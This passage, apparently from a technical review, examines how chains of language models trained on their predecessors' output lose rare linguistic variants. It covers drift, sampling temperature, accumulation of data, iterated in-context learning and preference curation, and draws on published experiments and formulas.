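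Rare content disappears first. A form that a model produces once in a million replies will probably be missing from a sample of 100,000, and the next model will then assign its probability to more common forms. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. If the models only reproduce the frequencies of a fixed list of outcomes, they form the copying chain described earlier, which always ends with a single outcome.

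The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. These continuations became the next training set, and the chain ran for nine generations. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut the model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34, which means it predicted the text much better. Training on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, perplexity rose only slightly.

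Later models wrote more of the sequences that the first model was likely to write, but also some that it would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, a model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The chain therefore accumulated mistakes as well as losing rare content.

However, the models generated this text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so produces very probable text rather than a random sample. This favours common forms, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss was due to drift.

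### What chance alone can remove

The copying model, in which each generation multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of examples, estimates the effect of drift alone. With 50,000 examples, a form that starts at 20% will be within about 1.1 percentage points of that share after ten generations in 95% of chains. On average, such a chain would take about 50,000 generations to settle on one form.

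Rare forms are much more likely to be lost. If a form is expected once in every 50,000 examples, the probability that a sample of 50,000 doesn't contain it is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. If it does appear, it faces a similar risk in the next generation.

| Expected appearances in 50,000 examples | Share | Missing from the first sample | Lost within ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 37% | 84% |
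| 5 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.005% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.1% | almost never | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 20% | almost never | almost never |

Over ten generations, chance alone mainly puts at risk forms that appear at most a few dozen times in the text one model generates to train the next, so it would not remove "couch" from a large general corpus.

The relevant N is the number of times a speaker could have used the form, which may be far smaller than the number of passages. If only one passage in a thousand contains such an opportunity, 50,000 passages contain about 50. A form used in 20% of them then has more than a 10% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Minority variants in specialized vocabulary or in a rarely used language could therefore be at risk even when their share is substantial.

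Real language models may lose fewer forms by chance than the table suggests, because they may have learned a missing form in pretraining or may construct it from similar ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, apply the same kind of calculation to total collapse, when only one outcome remains. They estimate that the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. Given the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. This is less reassuring for rare forms, which would disappear far sooner.

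### How sampling settings add a steady loss

Developers often sample at a temperature below 1 to get more reliable text. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two one-token forms to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.8 the power is 1.25, so if a model gives one form a probability of 20% and the other 80%, the rarer form appears 15% of the time. If each new model learns the resulting shares exactly and samples at the same temperature, the rarer form falls to 1.4% after five generations and to about 0.00025% after ten. A sample of 50,000 uses of the two forms would then probably not contain it at all.

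A larger sample would not prevent this loss, because it does not depend on chance. The loss resembles the production bias in Morgan and Levy's model of common phrases but is considerably stronger.

Nucleus sampling can abruptly complete the loss of the minority form. With a threshold of 95% and a temperature of 0.8, the form would vanish in the fourth generation, as soon as its competitor's probability passed 95%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also points out that low temperatures and tight cut-offs remove rare content from the next training set.

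Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect and push competing forms towards equal shares. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that a chain without fresh human data is very likely to end near one of these extremes, where either a few outcomes dominate or all are equally likely.

### Measured declines in diversity

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues ran chains of six models on three writing tasks. Each model was a fresh copy of OPT-350M, the first trained on human text and each later one on its predecessor's output. The table shows the sampling settings and the percentage of three-word sequences in the output that were distinct.

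| Task | Nucleus threshold | Temperature | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 10% | 0.3 | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 50% | 0.5 | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories | 90% | 0.7 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

For stories, the fall from human text to the first model was more than four times as large as the fall over the next five generations. The first model learned only from human text, so this loss cannot have come from another model. The sampling settings probably explain much of it. With a 50% threshold, a form with a 20% share would never appear if its competitor had 80%. With the settings used for stories, the same form would survive the first round and disappear in the second.

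Between the first and sixth story models, the measure of variety in sentence structure fell by more than half, while the measure of variety in meaning hardly changed. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the reverse in one line of Olmo 3 models, whose stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content after post-training. Although the measures differ, retraining without selection may erase more linguistic variants than post-training does, while post-training may erase more ideas.

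Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained every model from scratch in a chain of 50 generations. They used 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", because their correctness is easy to check. They measured diversity as the average number of changes needed to turn one expression into another.

When each model learned only from the previous model's output, fewer than ten distinct expressions remained by generation 21 and only one by generation 39. The output also became more accurate, so someone measuring only accuracy would have thought the chain was improving. About a fifth of the first model's expressions were not true, but by generation 6 every expression was true.

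They also let the dataset grow by adding new expressions to the old ones. Over 50 generations, diversity fell by about 36% when at most 1% of each addition was fresh original data, by 22% when 10% was, and by 11% when 25% was. These are single runs of a small model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In a further experiment, the original expressions were half true and half false, and each model again learned only from its predecessor. Of five runs, one moved quickly to only true expressions, one moved quickly to only false ones, one moved slowly towards true ones, and two kept an even balance for all ten generations. With 10,000 examples, drift alone would typically shift the balance by less than two percentage points in that time. Chance may have decided which kind became more common, but something must have amplified the imbalance. The sampling temperature of 0.8 is a likely cause, though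 errors in training may have contributed.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most studies of collapse had discarded the old data in each generation, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on a large set of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new set of the same size for training the next. Later models became steadily worse at predicting held-out original stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first model or better when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data here only means data from outside the chain.

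Having more data does not fully explain the result, since entirely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still led to a decline, though a slower one. The researchers also analysed a chain of simple linear models. If E₁ is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

replacing: n · E₁

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E₁

The second expression never exceeds about 1.64 times E₁, because the noise added in generation n affects only 1/n of the accumulated dataset, and squaring the error reduces its effect to 1/n².

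Accumulating examples across generations also limits drift. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give a formula for the variance that remains in a chain of bell curves, and the same arithmetic works for two competing forms. In the human-sized case, with ten examples per generation, replacing the old examples with new ones cut expected diversity from 0.32 to 0.11 in ten generations. If every learner also heard all the earlier examples, expected diversity would never fall below about 0.30. Qiao and colleagues prove that biased selection of the output removes this protection.

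Low-temperature sampling also weakens it. Suppose each generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, and the models sample at a temperature of 0.8. After ten generations, the 20% form would still make up about 10% of the accumulated text, compared with almost none under replacement. Its share would keep falling, but more slowly. This is consistent with the 36% loss that Briesch and colleagues measured in a growing dataset with little or no fresh data.

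Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged language models by their average prediction error, which hardly changes when a rare form disappears. Their experiments with pictures of faces show more directly which variants survive. After repeated training on accumulated data, an image model still varied features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses or other accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain standard assumptions. Without them, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly.

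Part of the dispute is over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the result was more consistent with avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising.

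Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers still have the older data when they train a new model, and their training sets have been growing and improving. Meta, for example, used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic fall in average performance. More relevant to minority variants, they expect models to lose rare content and some distinct groups of data, though they cannot say how much or how fast.

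Their argument concerns pretraining and applies less well to post-training, where developers often create a new set of examples for each model, as Olmo 3's developers did. Replacement describes that stage more realistically, although the base model has still learned from a large stock of human text.

### How much human text is enough

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a proof that even one real example can prevent collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the method as adding a single human-made data point to the training data. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* said it works in all cases.

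In an earlier version of the paper, *Lost in Retraining* (2025), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi add the outside example in every generation, not just once, but they note that its effect depends on the details of the model. They study exponential families, a class of statistical models far simpler than language models. One of these models describes the choice between two forms.

Suppose each generation learns from a large number of model-written examples and *m* human ones, and that people use the minority form with probability *q*. According to their general formula, the form's share *p* in the long run has the distribution

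f(p) ∝ p^(2mq − 1) (1 − p)^(2m(1 − q) − 1)

This distribution has an average of *q*, so the form is never permanently lost. But if *q* is 20% and each generation includes one human example, its share would be below 1% about a fifth of the time and above 50% about an eighth of the time. With 100 human examples per generation, it would usually stay within three percentage points of 20%.

The amount of model-written text does not appear in the formula because adding more weakens drift and the influence of the human example by the same factor. Like mutation in the chain of Bayesian learners, the human example can bring back a lost form, but only as often as people use that form. If the form makes up one in 50,000 human examples, a single example per generation would bring it back about once in 50,000 generations.

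Marchi and colleagues reach a much more demanding conclusion. In their model, data accumulate, and each generation adds μ human examples for every model-written one. The model's share θ of a form then changes at the rate

τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

where θ₀ is the form's share in human text, τ(θ) is its share after the sampling temperature has acted, and ε is training error. Their theorem gives a ratio μ that guarantees the model will stay close to a stable distribution.

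An earlier analysis had measured the closeness of distributions by straight-line distance, which can be misleading when there are many outcomes. If two models each spread their replies evenly over 5,000 words and share none of them, the straight-line distance between their distributions is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which is at its maximum whenever two distributions share no outcomes. By this measure, they suggest that the ratio of human to synthetic data should grow faster than n^2.5, where n is the number of possible outcomes, for the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The earlier analysis had implied that growth in proportion to n would be enough.

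The theorem's ratio of human to synthetic examples is sufficient but may be far higher than necessary. For two forms at 80:20, with a temperature of 1 and perfect training, the theorem requires just over 50 human examples for every synthetic one. But in that case τ(θ) equals θ, so the rate reduces to μ(θ₀ − θ), and any positive ratio eventually returns the model to the human share.

The conclusions differ mainly because the researchers ask different questions about the data. Jangjoo and colleagues ask whether a chain that copies without bias keeps any variety at all. Marchi and colleagues ask what would guarantee that every outcome stays near its proper share, even with low-temperature sampling and imperfect training.

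Their equation also covers the cases between these extremes. The table gives the level at which a form that starts at 20% would settle if models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and learned without error.

| Human examples per model-written example | Long-run share of the form |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 15.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the form would settle at 20% in all three cases. A little human text is therefore enough to offset drift in a common form, but offsetting a systematic loss requires a steady and substantial supply. This may be why Guo, Shang and colleagues found that adding about one fresh human story for every four synthetic ones barely slowed the decline. Their models generated text at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens.

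Developers who gather text from the web may not know the ratio of real to synthetic text in their data. Shumailov and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to track model-written text at that scale. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Model Non-Collapse*, study this situation mathematically, with learners that receive an unlabelled mix of real and synthetic examples.

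## Experiments that treat language models as iterated learners

Small samples and low temperatures can remove variants from a chain of models even if the models have no bias. Human chains also change because of their learners' expectations, and several research groups have tested whether the same is true of language models. Many of these experiments use in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

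Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave two OpenAI models a written version of an earlier experiment with people. It used an invented language with nine nouns, of which either five or three took the regular plural marker *ka* and the rest took other markers. The learners then formed plurals of six new nouns. The table shows how often they used *ka*.

| Regular nouns | *ka* in the input | Adults | Children | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
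|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 75.5% | 65% | 91.7% | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| 3 of 9 | 59.2% | 51.7% | 16.9% | 56.7% | 5.0% |

On average, o3-mini nearly matched its input, as adults did, although individual runs varied widely. GPT-4o nearly abandoned *ka* when most nouns were irregular, even though *ka* was still the most frequent marker. Which variants survive in a chain could therefore depend on the model, but Ma and Xu tested only one generation.

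### Do models sample or maximize?

Ren and colleagues treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their theory, every model starts with the same prior over hypotheses, which might be rules, languages or writing styles. Each model sees *m* examples from its predecessor, adopts the hypothesis that is most probable given those examples, and writes the next *m* examples. An optional interaction step excludes hypotheses that fail some task. Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on one hypothesis, which is at least a local maximum of the prior among the hypotheses that haven't been excluded.

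Their equations show why. If the examples are representative, a learner gives up its predecessor's hypothesis h′ for another hypothesis h only when

log(P(h) / P(h′)) > m · KL(h′‖h)

where P is the prior and KL(h′‖h) measures how different the data from the two hypotheses would be. Each change thus takes the chain to a hypothesis with a higher prior. Suppose the predecessor uses a form 20% of the time. With ten examples, the learner will switch to a language that uses it 10% of the time only if the prior makes that language at least 1.6 times as probable. With 100 examples, the ratio must be about 85. Ren and colleagues accept that a very wide transmission bottleneck slows the amplification of bias.

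This result assumes maximizers. In a chain of samplers, a less favoured hypothesis would keep coming back in proportion to its prior.

Ren and colleagues argue that in-context learning is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis, because one hypothesis dominates the posterior when there are enough examples. With that many examples, however, a learner that samples from the posterior and one that picks the most probable hypothesis would both copy their predecessor almost exactly, and the prior would hardly matter. The argument therefore does not show how models behave when examples are few, which is when a bias has most influence.

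In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) assumed that models sample. They showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A program used the prediction to generate the next ten flips. After 12 rounds, most of the 100 chains were close to all heads or all tails. In Reali and Griffiths's experiments, people treated words similarly, but their chains for coins mostly moved back towards equal numbers of heads and tails.

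Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model would also end at one extreme, through drift, if it only repeated the proportion it had seen. They call the result a "false prior" and propose a test. If a model only copies, 20% of the chains that start with 20% heads should end with all heads. If it samples, the starting point should not matter in the long run.

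GPT-4o-mini behaved like a copier. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached much the same distribution from every starting point, and that distribution was not concentrated at the extremes. When asked to predict how long a man of a given age would live, all six models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, behaved like samplers, so one model can act as different kinds of learner in different tasks. However, the test cannot rule out an extreme prior in GPT-4o-mini, because a copier is the limiting case of a Bayesian learner who expects one outcome to dominate.

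Sampling settings also matter. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in a row, giving them only the latest version each time. When the models always chose the most probable token, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences.

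### How a chain amplifies a bias

Ren and colleagues tested their theory with a puzzle about which of five objects switched on a light. A model inferred a rule from a few examples and wrote new examples that fit it. The next copy of the model then inferred its own rule from those new examples. Over successive rounds, the probability concentrated on one of the 243 possible rules.

The researchers also planted a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it made rules in which the screen was "off" more probable. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence against it, five of the six chains became almost certain that the screen was off.

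In another version, a program checked each rule against the eight original examples. The check raised the average number of examples that Claude 3 Haiku's final rules explained from 6.4 to 7.5. But 90% of the final rules had the screen off with or without the check. The check could not reduce this share, because the examples were compatible with the screen being off or having another status. Checking for correctness therefore does not protect a less favoured answer that is equally correct.

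A second experiment involved a bias the models already had towards common words. A model saw 20 acronyms with their expansions, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more for the next round. The researchers started five chains in which between 10% and 50% of the acronyms were common English words. That share ended above 92% in four chains and reached 44% in the one that started at 10%. The average rose from 30% to about 85%, as the models' bias turned a minority into a majority. Drift is unlikely to explain such a rise.

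When the experimenters passed on only uncommon acronyms, common words made up 22% to 50% of the final output. Selection could limit the bias, but the models kept reintroducing common words.

Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B through repeated rounds of DPO, with another model judging which replies were more helpful. The replies grew longer over the rounds, and telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited this growth. Because a judge chose the replies, the growth may reflect the judge's selection as much as Llama's own bias.

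### Ten generations of fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues ran their ten-generation chain with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, starting every generation from the same base model. They generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and repeated each condition five times. They measured verb forms in English, German and Turkish, but sentence structure only in English.

The experiment covered 50 grammatical constructions, from simple sentences to clefts such as "It was Ann who called." In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chain, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of their original entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Clefts and rhetorical questions fell below half of their original entropy after three or four generations, but simple transitive sentences stayed above half for all ten. Drift probably played little part, since even a fairly rare construction should appear hundreds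 of times in each generation's 50,000 passages.

Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%. Later models wrote "wringed" and "goed", much as young children do. On the study's regularity scale, English rose from 0.62 to 0.87, German from 0.48 to 0.70 and Turkish from 0.71 to 0.91.

Here "went" lost ground to the general *-ed* pattern, even though it is by far the most common past tense of "go" and so not a minority variant in the usual sense. Low-temperature sampling cannot easily explain this, since it should have made "goed" even rarer. The models may have been extending the rule themselves. However, the English measure covers a fixed set of 200 verbs, half of them irregular, so part of the change could have come from later models using irregular verbs less often.

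### What the quality filter preserved

In one condition, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored the passages, and only the top 70% went into the next generation's training set. The score reflected whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. The table compares the LLaMA-2 chains after ten generations.

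| Measure | Starting text | No filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in irregular English verb forms | – | 42.7% | 15.3% |
| Words in active use | 28,412 | 14,209 | 22,847 |
| Consistency of structure and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70% of the passages gave nearly the same results as no filter on the measures the researchers report for both, so the filter's benefit did not come from having fewer passages. A passage containing "goed" may well have scored poorly, which would have helped the irregular forms survive. But the filter probably could not stop "sofa" from replacing "couch", because a passage is equally easy to understand with either word.

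The last row of the table shows whether sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation before it fell. Guo and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for iterated learning, because they expect ordinary model collapse to produce only a decline. When they started from text that was already highly regular, the value still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. The later fall was much larger, so it is more convincing than the initial rise.

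### How closely the models match people

Guo and colleagues report a close match between their models and Morgan and Levy's human data, with an R² of 0.94. According to the caption of their graph, this number measures how well a straight line fits the models' results when frequency is on a logarithmic scale, not how well those results agree with the human data. The fitted slopes are similar, at −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people.

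The comparison is also hard to interpret. Morgan and Levy found that speakers vary least in the word order of common phrases, whereas the models lost the most variety in rare constructions. Both findings could be true, since a rare construction can disappear while the order of a common phrase becomes fixed. But similar slopes for such different outcomes are weak evidence of a shared cause. The human data also came from earlier publications, not from an experiment that tested people and models together.

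Another of their measures points the wrong way. The Zipf exponent α describes how quickly word frequency falls with rank:

frequency ∝ rank^(−α)

In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chain, the exponent of the word-frequency distribution, α, fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Guo and colleagues interpret this as narrowing, but a lower exponent normally means a flatter distribution. The most common word would be about 12 times as frequent as the tenth at 1.07, but only about seven times at 0.82. The active vocabulary also halved, which is better evidence that words disappeared.

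The results were similar at another temperature. English regularity reached 0.81 at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.87 at 0.8. The differences were also consistent across runs, but their exact size is uncertain because each condition had only five runs. The researchers report that their bootstrap 95% intervals would contain the true value only 81% to 83% of the time.

The study provides less evidence about preference tuning, because the chain included none. The quality filter selected passages, but no reward trained the model to prefer one reply to another. Restarting from the same base model also prevented losses from accumulating in the weights, as they can when developers tune the same model repeatedly.

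### Networks that kept their variants

Neural networks do not always make a language more regular. In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021) trained small networks to describe paths on a grid with phrases such as "up 2 left 3". The starting language mixed three types of sentence in equal parts: fixed order with markers that numbered the phrases, fixed order without markers, and free order with markers. Each new network started from random weights and learned from sentences sampled from its predecessor.

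The mix stayed fairly stable for 20 generations, apart from a slow increase in sentences that fitted none of the types. Passing on only half of the data made little difference. Lian and colleagues compare this stability to probability matching in people.

Selecting for short sentences removed variants that the learners would otherwise have preserved. When the experimenters sampled three sentences at a time and passed on the shortest, fixed-order sentences without markers replaced the other types within about five generations. Later networks dropped whole phrases, and the language became unintelligible.

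These networks were far simpler than language models and had no earlier exposure to language, which may be why they showed so little bias. Yet simple networks can amplify a bias if they have one. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, a 2026 review, describes a 300-generation simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) in which small networks, ten per generation, learned some kinds of quantifier more easily than others. The easier kind included expressions like "at least three", which stay true as the number grows. Starting from random meanings, the chains magnified this preference.

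A more recent simulation with a pretrained model, in Ring (2026), *The Min-Max theory of language behavior*, appears to show rapid regularization but is not good evidence that a learner caused it. The share of sentences with the subject before the verb rose from 92.0% to 99.8% over ten generations, which Ring calculated from GPT-2's output probabilities without retraining the model. According to the paper, each generation passed on the two word orders in proportion to their probabilities. That alone would have kept the share at 92%, so some other step must have strengthened the majority order.

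Ring also trained small models from scratch in each generation while varying word length and the penalty for errors on informative words. In the two experiments that used chains of these models, the subject came first between 49% and 52.4% of the time. Ring interprets some of the shifts within this range as abrupt changes in word order, but neither order came close to disappearing.

### Languages that people and models shape together

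*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs, using Llama 3 70B as the model. Partners learned invented names for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number, then used the names in a guessing game and could change them as they played.

In the final test, 84% of the labels from human pairs were unique, compared with 62% from model pairs. A repeated label means that the language has lost a distinction, which is different from losing one of two synonyms. But the human languages also had more flexible word order, and people seemed to introduce different ways of expressing the same attribute. Languages from mixed pairs were generally closer to the human ones.

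A human partner may therefore help preserve variation. However, the experimenters always used the model's most probable label, which would suppress alternatives even if the model had learned them. The partners also stayed the same throughout, so no new learner had to acquire the language.

*GlossoGen* (2026) adds that step. Teams of model agents developed a language over 14 rounds, and the experimenters then replaced the original partners with new agents. The newcomers performed better when they saw more of the earlier exchanges, but their success varied widely. Their performance measures whether they can use the language, which they might do perfectly well after dropping a synonym, so it doesn't show whether minority variants survive.

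## Repeated preference selection over generations

Midjourney, an image generator, usually offers users four pictures for each request, and they ask for a larger version of the one they like best. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains only pictures that users chose this way. Researchers call this curation, meaning that people or programs select which model outputs enter the next training set. If the same preference operates in every generation, a form at a slight disadvantage can become rarer each time until it disappears.

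### Retraining on what users pick

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe this process as a chain through data. In each generation, the current model produces K outputs, a user picks one, and the next model learns from a very large number of such picks. The user picks output x₁ with probability

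exp(r(x₁)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K)))

where r is the reward. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, the update rule is

p′(x) = p(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[ K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K))) ]

E is the average over the K − 1 competing outputs, which also come from the current model. An output becomes more common if H is above 1, meaning users pick it more often than they would by chance.

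Ferbach and colleagues prove that differences in reward eventually vanish. Write a for exp(r), and let M be the highest value of a that the starting model can produce. Comparing the picks with the outputs they came from, the average of a rises by

E[ Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)² / (K (a₁ + … + a_K)) ]

where the sum covers every pair of outputs. The denominator is never larger than K²M, and each squared difference is on average twice the variance of a. The rise is therefore at least

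(K − 1)/K · Var(a) / M

So the average reward keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. Because it cannot exceed M, the rises must add up to a finite total, which requires the variance to shrink to zero.

A chain can still produce many different outputs when they all earn the same reward. If the starting model gives the best-rewarded outputs a nonzero probability, the chain converges on those outputs and keeps their original proportions relative to one another. Two forms that users like equally would both survive, while a form they like slightly less would disappear.

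When K is very large, the competing outputs average out, so each generation multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After t generations, the probability is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t · r(x)), where p₀ is the starting model. The target of RLHF is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), so t generations of curation have the same effect as one round of RLHF on the starting model with β = 1/t. The equivalent KL penalty therefore weakens with each generation, even though users only pick the outputs they like and no one trains a reward model.

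### How fast a less preferred form declines

In the earlier example, the minority form starts at 20% and 60% of judges prefer the main form. With a very large K, the odds in favour of the main form grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation. After ten generations the minority form falls to 0.43%, the same share as after one round of tuning with beta at 0.1.

The decline is slower when users choose between two outputs. If q is the minority form's share, both outputs contain it with probability q², and the user has to pick it. The outputs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and in those cases the user picks the minority form 40% of the time. The next share is therefore

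q′ = q² + 0.4 · 2q(1 − q) = 0.8q + 0.2q²

This gives the form a share of 16.8% after one generation, 7.8% after five and 2.7% after ten. Once the form is rare, it loses about a fifth of its share in each generation. With four outputs to choose from, as in Midjourney, its share would be 1.0% after ten generations.

Drift is far slower than selection. With 50,000 examples per generation, chance would typically move a form's 20% share by about 0.2 percentage points, while a 60% preference for the competing form when two outputs are compared would lower it by 3.2 points. Even a 51% preference would bring the share down to 17% in ten generations, whereas drift alone would seldom move it by more than about one point. The two effects of a 60% preference and drift would be about equal in one generation if there were only 160 examples, but over time the random changes would partly cancel out and the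 effects of selection would not.

With a 60% preference, the form would fall below one use in 50,000 after about 43 generations with two outputs, or about 24 with a very large K. Drift would typically need tens of thousands of generations to leave a single form.

All of this assumes that the two outputs differ only in the form, or at least that the form affects the choice as much as the 60% implies. In ordinary use, people choose between replies for many reasons, and whether a reply says "couch" or "sofa" probably affects very few of their choices. The real preference for most variants may be much closer to 50%.

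### Keeping original data in the mix

Ferbach and colleagues also consider training sets that combine the picks with original data. If half of each training set is original and users choose between two outputs, the minority form stops declining when

q = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · (0.8q + 0.2q²)

which gives 17.2%. The table shows how the result depends on the amount of original data and the number of outputs. Without original data the form never settles above zero, so the first row gives its share after ten generations. The other rows give the share at which it settles.

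| Original data in each training set | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after ten generations) | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 15.4% |

Mixing in even 10% original data preserves the form indefinitely, though at less than half its original share. The developer can reuse the same original data in every generation, since the calculation ignores sampling error.

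Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the original data, but only if picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs each pick is chosen from. The share must be less than half with two outputs and less than a quarter with four. The half-and-half mix in the example is just outside this range and still ends up close to the original 20%, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

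Their mathematics also allows the "original" data to come from the first model instead of people. This would keep the chain close to the first model, but it could not restore anything that model had already lost.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a classifier in place of a user. When it rewarded pictures that looked like airplanes, airplanes dominated the output within ten generations. In another test, it rewarded any picture it could classify confidently. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data was original, the shares stayed roughly equal. The confidence test is more worrying for language, because a judge who wants only clear, fluent text may likewise favour the standard variety without intending to.

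### Judges who disagree

So far, all users have shared one reward. But the 60% could also reflect two groups, with six in ten judges always choosing one form and four in ten always choosing the other. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study this kind of disagreement in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They apply one of two rewards, chosen at random, to each pick, and call this pluralistic curation.

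With a large K, the model provably can settle on a stable mixture of the outputs that each reward favours, provided that the process does not reinforce other outputs and each reward clearly disfavours the other's favourites. As the preferences conflict more sharply, each group's share of the outputs approaches the share of picks that its reward decides. In the extreme case, the minority form in the example would rise from 20% to 40%, and the mixture would also be a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise between parties with unequal influence.

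The number of outputs turns out to be crucial. A judge who wants the minority form gets it if at least one of the K outputs contains it, and a judge who wants the main form is left with the minority form only if all of them do. The share in the next generation is

q′ = 0.4 (1 − (1 − q)^K) + 0.6 q^K

With K = 2, this reduces to 0.8q + 0.2q², the same formula as for a single shared preference, and the form disappears. With K = 3, its share stays at exactly 20%; with K = 4, it rises to about 32%, and with K = 10, to almost 40%. Choosing among more replies speeds up the loss of a form that everyone likes slightly less, but it protects a form that a minority strongly prefers. Preference tuning normally relies on comparisons between two replies, which in this model do not protect a committed minority.

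The preferences must also be strong. If each group preferred its own form by only 4 to 1, the minority form would settle at 33% with a very large K. At 1.5 to 1, it would eventually disappear.

In experiments with CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues found less protection than these calculations suggest. They used two rewards, each favouring one class, and measured the entropy of the classes in the final pictures. The entropy was 1.6 bits when each reward was used for half the picks, and 1.1 bits when the split was 40:60. At 30:70 it fell to 0.05 bits, about the same as with a single reward. A stable 30:70 mix of two classes would have had 0.88 bits, so the preference behind 30% of the picks had almost no lasting effect. Training errors or too few outputs per pick might explain this, but the experiment does not show which.

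They also retrained a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds. In each round, the model wrote 500 replies, a reward for either helpfulness or safety was used to select among them, and the model was fine-tuned on the selected replies. When both rewards were used equally, about 60% of two-word sequences in the final output were distinct, compared with 47–49% when only one reward was used. This supports the idea that mixed preferences slow the loss of variety. However, helpfulness and safety are different qualities of a reply, and using both may not help preserve a word that neither reward takes into account.

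### Preferences that follow the models

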